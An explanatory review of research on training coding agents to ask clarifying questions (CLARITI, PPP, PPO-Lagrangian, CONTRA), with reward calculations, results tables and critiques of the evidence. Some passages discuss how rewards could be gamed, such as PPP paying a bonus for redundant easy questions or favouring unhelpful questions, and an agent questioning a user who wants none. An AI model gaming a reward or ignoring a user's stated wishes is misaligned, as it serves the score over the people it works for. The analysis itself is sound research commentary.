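Answerability discourages questions that are specific to the issue but that the user couldn't answer. The judge tries to answer each question from the full issue and counts vague requests such as "Can you provide more details?" as unanswerable. Relevance then directs the remaining questions towards the categories with the highest weights. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that without relevance, questions cluster around external references and expected behaviour.

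If a list scores below 0.5 for either non-redundancy or diversity, the judge stops there and the list earns nothing for the remaining parts. The model therefore has to fix the simple faults before it can gain from better questions. Its scores improved in that order during training, with non-redundancy first, then diversity, and finally answerability and relevance. The average reward rose from about 0.2 to 0.6 in 200 training steps.

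### Scoring a list of three questions

In this invented example, a user writes, "Since I upgraded to version 2.1, removing duplicates from my customer table fails." The full issue also contains the error message. The model asks three questions that aren't similar to one another or to recent questions.

| Question | Redundant? | Answerable from the full issue? | Category weight |
|---|---|---|---|
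| What is the full error message? | No | Yes | 1.00 |
| Which version are you using? | Yes | Yes | 0.59 |
| In what order does the function build its index? | No | No | 0.60 |

One of the three questions is redundant, so non-redundancy is 0.67. Diversity is 1. Two of the three can be answered from the full issue, so answerability is also 0.67. The average weight is 0.73, and the reward is (0.67 + 1 + 0.67 + 0.73) / 4 = 0.77. If the question about the index were redundant too, non-redundancy would be 0.33 and the list would fail the first threshold.

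The question about the error message would earn a reward of 1 by itself. If the model also asks which of two duplicate records to keep, a useful, answerable question in the expected behaviour category, the average weight falls to 0.79 and the reward to 0.95, even though the agent would receive more information. The reward falls because it measures the average quality of the questions rather than the total value of the answers.

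This gives the model a reason to keep its lists short, even though the formula has no penalty for length. But it can't fully explain CLARITI's behaviour, because reinforcement learning increased the average number of questions from 1.5 to 3.0. For one issue in the plotting library Matplotlib, CLARITI asked nothing, while all of GPT-5's questions were unanswerable. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think this restraint is probably a by-product of the reward. It could depend heavily on how the training software scores an empty list, whose fractions have a denominator of zero.

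### Results on 250 issues

The main test used 250 rewritten issues from SWE-bench Verified, all from repositories that were not in the training data. GPT-5 played the simulated user and judged the questions. The table includes versions of CLARITI trained without part of the reward. Its last column is a rough estimate of the average number of answerable questions, calculated by multiplying the average number of questions by the share that were answerable.

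| Source of questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Share answerable | Answerable questions per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 | – | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% | 1.9 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% | 1.1 |
| CLARITI, supervised training only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38.2% | 0.6 |
| CLARITI without answerability | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34.1% | 0.9 |
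| CLARITI without relevance | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39.0% | 0.9 |
| None, but the agent sees the full issue | 41.6% | 0 | – | – |

With CLARITI's questions, the agent solved 92 issues, three more than with GPT-5's. This lead of 1.2 percentage points is no evidence that CLARITI's questions are better, because the standard error of the difference is about 4.3 points if the two sets of results are independent. There is stronger evidence that CLARITI achieved about the same success with 41% fewer questions, although the true success rates could still differ by several points in either direction.

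Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that CLARITI reached 88% of the success rate achieved when the agent had the full issue. Much of that success came from the 22.4% of issues the agent could solve without asking questions. Complete information could add another 19.2 percentage points. CLARITI recovered 14.4 of those points (75%) by asking questions, and GPT-5 recovered 69%.

The comparison was also harder for GPT-5. Its prompt called for a limited number of targeted questions without specifying how many, and GPT-5 had not been trained on which categories the researchers considered valuable. It would have been useful to also test GPT-5 when it had to choose its three best questions, since it is unclear how much worse it would have done.

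CLARITI did learn to choose different questions from GPT-5. It asked about error information in 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5, and about reproduction steps in 19.6%, compared with 30.2% for GPT-5. Still, more than a third of CLARITI's questions were about reproduction steps or versions, information that made no measurable difference in *RealSWE*.

### Which parts of the training mattered

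After supervised training alone, the questions barely helped. The agent solved 24.2% of issues, compared with 22.4% without questions. (The 24.2% can't come from a single run on all 250 issues, because that would be 60.5 issues solved.) Reinforcement learning added 12.6 points, about three standard errors, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

CLARITI asked twice as many questions as the supervised model and so obtained about twice as many answers. It also chose more of its questions from the highly weighted categories. A larger share of answerable questions does not explain the result, since that share was 38.2% after supervised training and 37.3% for the finished model. An experiment that made the supervised model ask three questions could have separated the effect of quantity from that of quality.

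Removing relevance from the reward lowered the success rate by 4.8 percentage points, or 12 issues. This is only slightly more than one standard error, so the evidence that the category weights help is weak. The model trained without relevance also asked fewer questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues did not report how removing non-redundancy or diversity affected the success rate.

Removing answerability had a much larger effect, lowering success from 36.8% to 24.4%. The researchers conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its context with useless material. But the agent still solved slightly more issues with these questions than with none, so the result doesn't show harm directly. They would have to argue that the bad questions cancelled out the benefit of the good ones.

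The other rows of the table make this doubtful. The models without answerability and without relevance both got about 0.9 answers per issue. The model without answerability also asked roughly 1.6 unanswerable or redundant questions, and the model without relevance asked 1.3. A difference of 0.3 questions seems too small to explain a gap of 7.6 points in success. CLARITI asked about 1.9 such questions per issue and GPT-5 about 3.2, yet the agent did far better with both.

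Training without the answerability reward may instead have changed which answerable questions the model asked, or chance may have widened the gap. In a separate analysis, success levelled off as the number of questions grew and the answerable share declined. This is also weak evidence that unanswerable questions do harm, because harder issues may prompt more questions. A direct test would add unanswerable questions, each with the reply "I don't know", to a fixed list of good ones.

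### The Sphinx example

In issue sphinx-10435, the documentation generator Sphinx added unwanted spaces around short pieces of highlighted code in PDF files. The rewritten issue mentioned the spaces but omitted details of the error, the steps to reproduce it and the software versions.

CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduced the problem with Python highlighting, and the relevant software versions. GPT-5 asked four longer questions. In one, it asked for a minimal project and the intermediate file that Sphinx generates, and whether the spaces in that file were explicit characters or stretchable gaps inserted by the typesetting system. Someone who had only noticed a badly formatted PDF might not know how to tell. The judge rated all three of CLARITI's questions answerable and this GPT-5 question unanswerable.

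Apart from the mention of Python highlighting, CLARITI's questions would suit almost any formatting bug, although Vijayvargiya and colleagues present them as tailored to the issue. The example also raises doubts about the judge, which marked GPT-5 Nano's question as redundant even though it asked for a minimal snippet that reproduced the problem, much as CLARITI did. The full wording may explain the different verdicts, since Nano's question had a second part and the paper prints shortened versions.

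### The issue text as a stand-in for the user

Judging answerability from the issue text is easy and repeatable, and *Ambig-SWE* had already limited its simulated user's knowledge in a similar way. But users know things they don't write down, and can usually name their operating system even if the issue never mentioned it. They can also make decisions. For an issue about formatting years in the web framework Django, GPT-5 Nano asked how to handle years before year 0 and after 9999. The judge marked the question as unanswerable because the issue didn't cover such years, although a project maintainer could have chosen a rule. Training on these verdicts discourages questions that require the user to make a new decision.

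As with damaged exercises, the simulated user can make users look more capable than they are. A real user who left out a program that reproduces the bug may not have written one yet.

*What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (Zimmermann, Premraj and colleagues, 2010) reports a survey of developers and bug reporters from the Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla projects, with 466 responses. Developers considered steps to reproduce, stack traces and test cases the most helpful items, and reporters found the same items among the hardest to provide. Reporters largely knew what developers needed (their views had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the developers' own), but what they provided bore almost no relation to those needs.

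CLARITI's reward does not depend on whether a question takes five seconds or an hour to answer, as long as the answer is in the issue. The reporters in the survey had each filed at least 25 bug reports, so less experienced users would probably find it even harder to provide test cases and stack traces.

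## Charging the agent for the user's effort (PPP)

CLARITI's reward treats every answerable question alike, however much work the answer takes. PPP, a method from Carnegie Mellon University and the agent project OpenHands, classifies questions by how much effort they require from the user and deducts points for the harder ones. The name stands for productivity, proactivity and personalization, which the reward scores separately. CLARITI only writes questions for another agent. Sun and colleagues used PPP to train the agent that does the work, so the agent also learns when to interrupt its work and ask.

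### Simulated users with preferences

The training environment, UserVille, turns existing tasks into conversations. A language model first rewrites each GitHub issue as a vague request, with instructions to keep at most one key detail and to generalise or remove the rest. This cuts the average issue from 193.8 words to 11.4. The simulated user has the original issue as its specification, which is hidden from the agent.

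At each step, the agent writes some reasoning and calls a tool, for example to search the code or open a file. It asks the user questions through another tool, `ask_user`. The agent can therefore choose between asking a question and reading another file, and it can look for an answer in the project before it interrupts the user.

In one example, the vague request contains only an error message and a complaint that removing a column from a time series produces this confusing error. The agent spent 14 turns exploring the code and trying without success to reproduce the error. It then asked which operations had led to the message. The user explained that they had added a column called `flux` to the list of required columns and then removed it. With this information, the agent wrote a correct fix.

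Each simulated user also has one of 20 stated preferences about questions. Sun and colleagues used twelve in training and held back the other eight for testing. The training preferences mostly concern how many questions the agent asks, when it asks them and how hard they are. One user wants no questions, another wants at least three, and a third answers only at the beginning. Others want multiple-choice questions, or expect the agent to try the task before asking. The held-out preferences concern the form of the questions, such as wanting them in Italian, in capital letters, without commas or with a joke.

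Simple counts are enough to check four of the preferences, and two others set no requirement. A language model judges whether the agent complied with the remaining 14.

### Three levels of effort

The simulated user assigns each question to one of three levels. The examples in this table are invented.

| Effort | What an answer requires | Example | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Only information from the original issue | What does the error message say? | +0.05 if every question is at this level |
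| Medium | Information the issue lacks; the user thinks about it and replies "I don't know" | Did the previous version have this problem? | −0.1 per question |
| High | Extra work, such as reading code or debugging | Which function builds the index? | −0.5 per question |

The low level is close to what CLARITI calls "answerable", and neither accounts for how much work the answer would take a real user. PPP adds a distinction between questions that only waste the user's time and questions that make the user do part of the agent's job.

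The total reward is the sum of the task score, this effort term and a preference term. The preference term adds 0.05 if the agent fully complies with the user's preference and otherwise subtracts an amount that depends on the preference. The agent loses 0.1 for asking an overlong question when the user wants short ones, and 1 for asking any question when the user wants none.

### Two rollouts compared

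Suppose a user writes "removing duplicates from my customer table fails" and prefers short questions. Two functions need changing, and the agent must name them. Its task score is F1, which combines the share of named functions that are correct with the share of correct functions it named.

In the first invented rollout, the agent asks what the error message is, then names both correct functions and one wrong one. Two-thirds of its list is correct and nothing is missing, so F1 is 2 × 0.67 × 1 / (0.67 + 1) = 0.8. In the second, the agent asks the same question, then asks which function builds the index, and names only the two correct functions.

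| | One easy question | One easy and one hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Task score | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Effort term | +0.05 | −0.50 |
| Preference term | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Total reward | 0.90 | 0.55 |

Training favours the first rollout, although its answer is worse. If the simulated user had rated the second question medium instead of high, the second rollout would have scored 0.95, more than the first. The behaviour the agent learns can therefore depend on how the simulated user distinguishes "I don't know" from "I would have to look that up".

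PPP clips each of these totals to between 0 and 1 before passing it to GRPO. A rollout that names exactly the right functions is already at the upper limit, so the bonuses cannot raise its score. A rollout that finds none of them scores 0 whether it asks five hard questions or no questions, so the penalties discourage hard questions only when the agent has at least partly succeeded.

The small bonus can matter a lot on tasks the agent cannot solve. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group fail, four after asking one easy question and four without asking anything. If we ignore the preference term and assume that rollouts without questions earn no bonus, the first four total 0.05 each and the other four total 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the totals, so the rollouts that asked end up 1 standard deviation above the average and the others 1 below. The update therefore favors asking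 as strongly as it would favor success if four rollouts had solved the task perfectly and four had failed. As a result, PPP can teach an agent to ask easy questions even where the answers don't help.

### Why the agent only finds the functions

Sun and colleagues trained the agent on function localisation, the task in the example above, because training on complete repairs takes too much computing power. Training ran for 200 steps with a batch size of 64 and eight rollouts per task, which comes to 102,400 agent runs if the batch size counts tasks rather than rollouts. Each repair run would need its own container where the agent can edit the project and run its tests. Localisation needs only read access to the code, and scoring a run means comparing two lists of function names.

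F1 also gives partial credit, so an agent that finds one of three functions scores higher than one that finds none. This makes the rollouts in a group less likely to get identical scores, which would give GRPO no training signal.

Localisation, however, rewards a somewhat different set of questions. In the duplicates example, the agent needs a definition of a duplicate before it can write the program. But the same function may need changing whatever the definition, in which case asking would not improve F1. This is a significant omission, because the description of the desired behaviour was the information agents most needed in *RealSWE*. Sun and colleagues later tested their localisation agent on full repairs.

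The training tasks came from SWE-Gym, a collection of issues for training coding agents. Each task appeared 12 times as a vague request from users with different preferences and once in its precise form. The policy was Seed OSS 36B, the ByteDance model that also made the repairs in the CLARITI experiments. GPT-5 Nano simulated the users.

### How much the questions helped

Sun and colleagues isolated the value of asking by training the agent in three settings: precise issues and no contact with the user, vague requests and no contact, and vague requests with permission to ask questions.

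Without interacting with the user, the trained agent reached an F1 of 64.50 on precise issues and 44.11 on issues rewritten to be vague. This difference measures the loss from vagueness, although the paper's introduction presents it as the benefit of interaction. When the trained agent could ask questions about the vague issues, it scored about 58, recovering roughly two-thirds of the loss.

Before training, Seed OSS did not use the `ask_user` tool well, and it scored about 36 on vague requests with or without it. Interaction had helped untrained models in *Ambig-SWE*, but the prompt there required them to ask.

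### The reward with parts removed

The main test used vague versions of 488 issues from SWE-bench Verified and averaged the results over all 20 preferences. Besides F1, it measured the share of low-effort sessions and how often the agent followed the user's preference. A session does not count as low-effort if the agent asks any medium- or high-effort question, or if it gives a wrong answer to a vague request without asking anything. The preference measure includes only sessions in which the agent asked a question.

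| Model | Task score (F1) | Low-effort sessions | Preference followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 55.83 | 36.60% | 12.96% |
| Seed OSS 36B before training | 38.59 | 43.70% | 69.07% |
| Trained with the full PPP reward | 56.26 | 75.55% | 89.26% |
| Without the effort term | 53.35 | 37.75% | 94.21% |
| Without the preference term | 55.48 | 87.15% | 47.25% |
| Task score only | 56.77 | 42.45% | 57.43% |

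The last row matters most. An agent rewarded only for finding the right functions matched the agent with the full reward to within a negligible half a point of F1. But only 42% of its sessions were low-effort, compared with 76% for the full-reward agent, and it followed preferences less often than before training. A task score alone can teach an agent to get information from the user, but without a penalty for questions, the agent has no reason to prefer easy ones to ones that require the user to debug the code.

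Sun and colleagues suggest that considerate questions also improve the agent's work, because an agent trained without the effort term asks many hard questions instead of targeting what is blocking it. That version did score three points lower on F1 than the full version, but the version trained on the task score alone, which also lacked the effort term, had the highest F1 of all. The safer reading is that PPP made the agent much less demanding with no visible loss of accuracy.

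The two interaction terms partly worked against each other. Without the preference term, the share of low-effort sessions was almost 12 points higher than with the full reward. This may be because some preferences are hard to satisfy with easy questions alone. For example, if a user wants at least three questions, the agent has three chances to ask one that the user can't answer from the issue.

Sun and colleagues also trained an agent for web research and tested it on 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which require searching a collection of documents. Its share of correct answers rose from 18.20% to 26.63% with the full reward, and to 25.45% with the task score alone. The share of low-effort sessions rose from 37.60% to 47.69%, a smaller increase than in the programming task.

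Averaged over both tasks and all three measures, PPP scored 62.04, which was 16.7 points more than the untrained Seed OSS and 21.6 more than GPT-5. Most of the lead over GPT-5 came from behaviour that PPP was trained to show, and the two were level on the programming task. GPT-5's share of low-effort sessions is also hard to interpret, because a model can do badly by asking hard questions or by guessing wrongly without asking.

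GPT-5 Nano rated the effort both in training and in this test, so the agent may partly have learned which questions that model rates as easy. Sun and colleagues checked the results with other simulated users and in a study with programmers.

### Asking about vague requests and leaving precise ones alone

Before training, the agent asked a question on 50% of the vague programming requests. After training, it asked on 100% of them but still rarely asked on precise ones. On vague web research requests, the rate rose from 51% to 85%. Most of the models in *Ambig-SWE* could not tell vague requests from precise ones.

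The definitions of effort help explain why the agent rarely asks questions when the issue is precise. Once the agent has read the full issue, any question that would get it new information must go beyond the issue, and so counts as medium- or high-effort. The only low-effort questions left are those whose answers the agent has already seen. As written, the reward would still add 0.05 for such a redundant question, because PPP has no equivalent of CLARITI's non-redundancy score. The low ask rate suggests that the agent did not learn to exploit this.

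These two kinds of request are easy to tell apart, however. One averages 11 words and the other 194, so a rule that asks whenever the request is shorter than 50 words would probably do nearly as well. The harder cases are long, detailed issues that omit one crucial fact, and short requests that are clear. The test contained neither by design, so it can't show whether the agent recognises missing information or only reacts to short requests.

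If the 100% ask rate covers all 20 preferences, the agent questioned even the user who wants no questions. The preference score would do little to reward the agent for holding back, since the average excludes sessions without questions.

### From more questions to better ones

During training, the average number of questions per programming task rose from about 0.5 to 1.2. Low-effort questions increased steadily, medium-effort questions rose and then declined, and high-effort questions remained very rare. Sun and colleagues interpret this as two phases: the agent first learns to ask more questions, then to ask better ones. Without the effort term, medium- and high-effort questions kept increasing.

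The two phases may result from how GRPO compares rollouts. Early in training, only some rollouts for a task contain questions. A rollout that gets a useful answer can easily score higher than those without questions, even if it loses 0.1 for another question that the user couldn't answer. GRPO then makes both questions more likely. Once nearly every rollout contains a question, GRPO mainly compares rollouts with better and worse questions, and the 0.1 penalty can determine which of them it reinforces.

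### How far the penalties decide the outcome

UserVille doesn't measure how much time a hard question takes a person, or how much a correct list of functions is worth to them. Sun and colleagues chose the values 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 by trial, aiming for a reasonable number of questions. Their preliminary experiments show how strongly the agent responded to these values.

| Effort term | Questions per task | Good questions per task | Share of good questions |
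|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
| Penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

The penalties removed more than four-fifths of the questions, including about 70% of the good ones. Adding the bonus of only 0.05 brought the number back up by more than a third. These experiments compared having a penalty or bonus with not having one, but did not test other values, such as a penalty of 0.25 instead of 0.5 for a hard question.

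A short calculation indicates what such a change might do. Suppose a good answer would raise the task score by 0.2, but the agent isn't sure whether its question will turn out to be easy or hard for the user. With probability p it is easy, and the agent gains 0.2 plus the bonus of 0.05. Otherwise it is hard, and the agent gains nothing and loses 0.5. Leaving aside the limits of 0 and 1, asking pays if

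0.25p − 0.5(1 − p) > 0

or when p is above 67%. Lowering the penalty to 0.25 would reduce this threshold to 50%. If the question risks only a medium rating, with its penalty of 0.1, the agent should ask whenever p is above 29%. The penalties thus define how confident the agent has to be before it bothers someone, and a different team could reasonably have chosen a more inquisitive agent or a more reserved one.

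Some of the preference penalties are much larger. Six of the 12 training preferences concern the number or timing of questions, and for four of these, a violation loses the agent at least 1 point, as much as the whole task is worth. With the user who wants at least three questions, an agent that finds every function but asks only two questions scores almost nothing. For users with these four preferences, the formula practically determines how many questions to ask or when to ask them, so the agent has little left to learn about whether a question is worthwhile.

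In *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026) describe PPP's reward signals as handcrafted and doubt that adjusting a penalty is enough. They trained agents with a fixed deduction for every action that involved the user and tried three sizes of deduction. The deductions reduced the burden on the user but could also lower task performance, because the agents explored less.

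Their experiments used guessing games instead of programming, and they penalised the agent for submitting answers for the user to check. PPP, by contrast, doesn't penalise easy questions, however many the agent asks. That may be why its penalties did not reduce the task score.

Yao and colleagues propose an alternative that first uses examples from GPT-4o to teach the agent to plan its queries and revise its assumptions. Reinforcement learning then penalises specific behaviours, such as turning to the user twice in a row without gathering information in between. These penalties are also set by hand, though the results remained stable when the researchers varied them tenfold. Removing them had much the same effect as removing PPP's effort term. Without the penalties, the share of a 4-billion-parameter model's actions that involved the user rose from 21% to 38% in one game and from 29% to 87%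 in another, while the score in the first game barely changed.

PPP's formula has no setting for the average number of questions per task, so a developer who wants an average of one has to adjust the penalties and retrain until the agent reaches it. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (Rajput and Vogelstein, 2026) criticizes this repeated tuning and instead makes the question budget an explicit constraint on training.

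## Training under a limit on the number of questions (PPO-Lagrangian)

In PPO-Lagrangian, which Rajput and Vogelstein tested in October 2026, the developer sets a limit on the average number of questions per task. The algorithm then raises or lowers the penalty for each question during training until the model stays within the limit. The method is named after the Lagrange multiplier, a standard mathematical tool for turning a limit into a penalty.

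### A price that adjusts itself

The aim of training is to

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where R is the share of hidden tests that the final program passes, C is the number of questions in the conversation and d is the budget. E stands for the average over all training tasks. With d = 0.5, the model may ask two questions about one task if it asks none about three others.

Alongside PPO's usual critic, a second one estimates how many questions to expect. Each reply therefore gets one advantage for tests and one for questions, both rescaled to the same spread, and training combines them:

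A = A_tests − λ × A_questions

The multiplier λ is the price of a question. It changes after every batch of 32 conversations:

λ ← λ + 0.1 × (q − d)

Here q is the average number of questions in the batch, and λ always stays between 0 and 10.

Suppose the limit is an average of 0.5 questions and the penalty per question starts at 0. The first batch contains 32 questions, an average of 1.0, so the penalty rises by 0.1 × (1.0 − 0.5) to 0.05. The second contains 24 questions, an average of 0.75, so the penalty rises by another 0.025 to 0.075.

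A question that helps only slightly might have an advantage of 0.06 for tests and 1 for questions. Without a penalty, its total advantage is 0.06, so training makes it more likely. The first penalty, 0.05, reduces the total to 0.01. The second, 0.075, reduces it to −0.015, so training makes the question less likely. The same penalties have little effect on a question with a test advantage of 0.5. If a later batch contains only 12 questions, an average of 0.375, the penalty falls by 0.0125.

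Once the Lagrange multiplier settles, the method amounts to a fixed penalty per question. Yao and colleagues found that this kind of penalty could harm the task score.

The penalty per question is in effect a running total of past overshoots. It keeps rising while the model exceeds the limit, even if the model is already asking fewer questions, and it stays high for a while after the model reaches the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe how this makes training oscillate and overshoot. They dampen the oscillations by also adjusting the penalty for the current overshoot and how fast it is changing. Rajput and Vogelstein used the plain update, with small batches. Judging by the spread of question counts in their test results, the average count in a batch would vary by about 0.11 through chance alone.

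The penalty on questions affects the decision to ask only indirectly. Each reply begins with a marker showing whether a question or a program follows, and the model is trained only on the text after the marker. A higher penalty therefore makes the wording of a question less likely, and the decision to ask shifts because it depends on the same weights. Rajput and Vogelstein chose this design so that a single marker would not get all the credit or blame for a conversation.

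### Counting questions instead of messages

The simulated user, GPT-4o-mini, counts the separate pieces of information that each message requests, because a limit on messages would let the model pack ten questions into one. In one test conversation, the model had to write a function that checks whether a list is sorted, but the description broke off in the middle of a rule about duplicates. The model asked about the sort order and the duplicates in a single message, which counted as two questions.

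A broad question counts the same toward the limit as a narrow one. For another exercise, whose description ended after "the sum of squared", a trained model asked what the task was and received the whole missing description, including a rule about rounding. A person would have to write more to answer that question than to name a sort order.

Training also limited conversations to an average of four turns, but no batch averaged more than 3.33.

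### Results with different budgets

Rajput and Vogelstein trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, an open model from 2024, on HumanEvalComm, the collection of damaged Python exercises that *ClarifyCoder* also used. They used 303 damaged descriptions for training, 52 for choosing among saved versions of the model, and 417 for testing. They kept all versions of each exercise in the same group.

The score is the average share of tests passed, so a program that passes eight of ten tests earns 0.8. This is more lenient than the Pass@1 reported for ClarifyCoder, which requires a program to pass every test, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

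| Budget | Better run: tests passed | Better run: questions per task | Other run: tests passed | Other run: questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 69.0% | 0.856 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 71.9% | 0.453 (the only figure given for this budget) | 68.3% | – |
| 0.75 | 76.1% | 0.782 | 74.8% | 0.719 |
| 1.0 | 77.8% | 0.859 | 76.4% | 1.072 |

With a budget of 0.5, the model passed about as many tests as before training and asked about half as many questions. With 0.75, both runs passed more tests and asked fewer questions than the untrained model. This is the "Pareto dominance" in the paper's title, and no other budget achieved it. With 1.0, the better run gained almost nine points while asking questions practically as often as the untrained model.

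The budget applies only during training, so the finished model can exceed it. The better run with a budget of 0.75 went slightly over, by an amount that chance could explain. The other run with a budget of 1.0 went over by more than chance would easily explain.

The differences between budgets are less certain than the gains over the untrained model. Two runs with the same budget differed by 1.3 to 3.6 points, so the gap of about 1.6 points between the averages for 0.75 and 1.0 could be due to chance variation between training runs. The 417 test descriptions are variants of at most 100 exercises. The paper's significance tests treat each description separately, but a model that learns to solve one exercise may improve on several variants at once, so the tests look more precise than they are.

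Budgets of 1.5 and 2.0 brought no further improvement. Rajput and Vogelstein infer that beyond a certain budget, the friction of another question outweighs its benefit, but they did not measure friction. At these budgets, the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty per question, stayed near zero, so training settled without an effective limit. The results therefore can't establish what would have happened if the model had asked more.

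### Did the questions improve, or the programs?

Rajput and Vogelstein attribute the gains to better questions and better code. The first evidence for better code comes from the runs with budgets of 1.5 and 2.0, which amounted to ordinary PPO and still beat the untrained model. The limit controlled how often the model asked, but the model could improve without it.

Conversations without questions also suggest that much of the improvement came from better programming. With a budget of 1.0, the share of tests passed rose from 73.7% to 81.1% in these conversations and from 67.8% to 77.4% in conversations with exactly one question. If better programming contributed the same 7.4 points in both groups, better questions would account for only about 2.2 of the 9.6 points gained in conversations with one question.

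That estimate is rough because each model chose when to ask, so the groups contain different exercises. Rajput and Vogelstein found that, among exercises whose descriptions were cut short, the trained models had learned to skip questions on the easier ones, while the untrained model skipped them at random. Some of the apparent gain on exercises without questions therefore reflects better choices about when to ask.

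In conversations where both the untrained model and the model trained with a budget of 0.75 asked exactly one question, the trained model passed 7.1 percentage points more tests. The number of questions can't explain this difference, but the trained model may have asked a better question or made better use of a similar answer.

Individual conversations show both kinds of improvement. In the exercise about squared numbers, the untrained model didn't know what to compute but asked what to do with an empty list. The simulated user replied that the documentation did not specify this, and the model submitted the single character `0`. The trained model asked about the task itself, which was clearly a better question.

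In another exercise, the description said only "Given length of a side and high, return." The untrained model asked whether "high" meant the height of a triangle. After the simulated user confirmed this, the model submitted the correct formula, `0.5 * a * h`, but without the enclosing function, and failed every test. A trained model wrote the complete function without asking. Rajput and Vogelstein present this as an example of efficient clarification, since the question was unnecessary. But the untrained model failed because of a formatting error, which training could fix without teaching it anything about asking questions. The function's name, `triangle_area`, also revealed the task.

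*ACECODER* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on test results alone, without clarifying questions, also improved the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B.

The breakdown by damage type adds some detail:

- **Ambiguous descriptions:** all the models scored close to the maximum, however many questions they asked, which left little for a question to improve.
- **Contradictory descriptions:** the trained models did better both with and without questions. Rajput and Vogelstein attribute this to better code.
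- **Descriptions cut short:** the trained models were better at choosing when to ask.
- **Two or three kinds of damage at once:** these 151 descriptions were harder for every model than the 266 with one kind. The trained models tended to ask more questions about them, although nothing in the reward labelled them as harder.

The last result is the best evidence that the models learned to ask questions where they are most useful. One question can rarely clear up two separate faults, so it makes sense to ask more about descriptions that have two.

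In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), Berant, Chen and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 9B to answer factual queries. As a control, which this study lacks, they also trained a version only on good direct answers. On ambiguous queries from the AmbigQA dataset, the original model scored an F1 of 14.3 when it had to answer directly. Training on direct answers raised this to 16.4, and training on whole conversations raised it to 19.9. Better answers alone could therefore explain over a third of the gain on ambiguous queries, and about 70% of the gain on clear ones.

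Rajput and Vogelstein suggest a similar experiment that would freeze the model's ability to write code and train it only to ask questions. A simpler test, with no new training, would have the trained and untrained models each write programs from the other's questions and answers. If the trained model's questions were better, both models should write better programs from them.

### Why tight budgets did badly

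Models trained with question budgets of 0 and 0.25 passed fewer tests than the untrained model. Rajput and Vogelstein conclude that suppressing questions too strongly hurts performance. But the untrained model did better in conversations without questions than in those with one, so the lack of questions may not have caused the drop.

Another possible explanation is the training method, which combines the two advantages and then rescales the total to a constant size. A high penalty on questions (λ) therefore reduces the influence of the tests. At λ = 3, their weight falls to 1/√(1 + 3²), about 0.32. With a limit of 0 questions, every question raises the penalty and nothing can lower it, so the model may have received too little feedback on its programs.

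Neither model kept to its limit. The model with a limit of 0 questions per task never stopped asking within the 80 training steps. The other met its limit of 0.25 on the 52 validation descriptions but asked 0.417 questions per task in the test. Each limit had only one run.

### Clear requests and missing details

HumanEvalComm contains no intact descriptions, so the study can't show whether a trained model refrains from asking questions when a request is clear. The untrained model's 0.856 questions per task could be too many or too few for ordinary work, depending on how many requests are unclear. If only one request in five needed a question, an average of 0.75 questions per task would allow many unnecessary ones.

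Penalizing a model for asking questions doesn't guarantee that it will ask only when necessary. Berant and colleagues' model asked on 40% of ambiguous AmbigQA queries, but also on 26% of clear ones. These figures are averages over several penalty sizes, including zero.

As with ClarifyCoder, the model may also remember some of the original exercises. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a check for this, in which a model is shown the first 60% of a problem to see whether its continuation contains the correct answer. A high success rate may mean that the problems were in the training data. Running the same check on HumanEval would help separate good guesses from recall.

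### One model for several budgets

PPO-Lagrangian removes the search for the right penalty, but each budget still needed its own training run. Rajput and Vogelstein trained ten models to cover seven budgets.

Berant and colleagues instead put the penalty for asking a question in the model's input. During training, each question deducted 0, 2 or 20 points, with a perfect answer worth 100. The trained model asked questions in 55% of AmbigQA conversations when there was no penalty and in 18% at the highest penalty. It also adjusted to penalties it had not seen in training. Prompting was less reliable. When prompted, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the penalty rose, from 24% to 50%.

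A user could change such a penalty from one task to the next without retraining the model. Tom A. (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, reports a similar result for agents that must limit their use of computing resources to a stated budget. Penalizing an agent for exceeding its budget taught it to follow different budgets, although each environment and type of resource needed its own agent. Neither experiment involved questions about code.

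### Testing a question by running programs

*CONTRA*, the training-free method from October 2026, first has a language model propose as many questions as it can, each with two plausible answers. The model then discards questions that are unrelated to the program's required behaviour or already answered by the request. To discard a question as already answered, it has to quote the passage that answers it.

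For each remaining question, the model writes three programs for each of its two answers, and CONTRA runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if two of the three programs for an answer agree on it. CONTRA keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input.

In the duplicates example, the two answers would be "remove identical rows" and "keep one row per e-mail address". Given a table in which one customer has two phone numbers, the first set of programs returns two rows and the second returns one, so CONTRA keeps the question. InfoPO could reward a question about what to call a variable, but CONTRA drops it because both sets of programs return the same table.

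Requiring two programs to agree protects against bugs. An older method, ClarifyGPT, asks questions when several programs written for the same request behave differently, but they may differ only because one of them is wrong.

CONTRA then picks up to five of the surviving questions, one at a time, taking earlier answers into account. The test used *ClarifyCodeBench*, a benchmark by Fang, Li and colleagues (2026). To build it, two doctoral students deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming problems and wrote the question that would recover each detail. The test also included 80 intact problems.

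The table shows averages for agents using GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that were about a deleted detail, and recall is the share of deleted details that the agent asked about.

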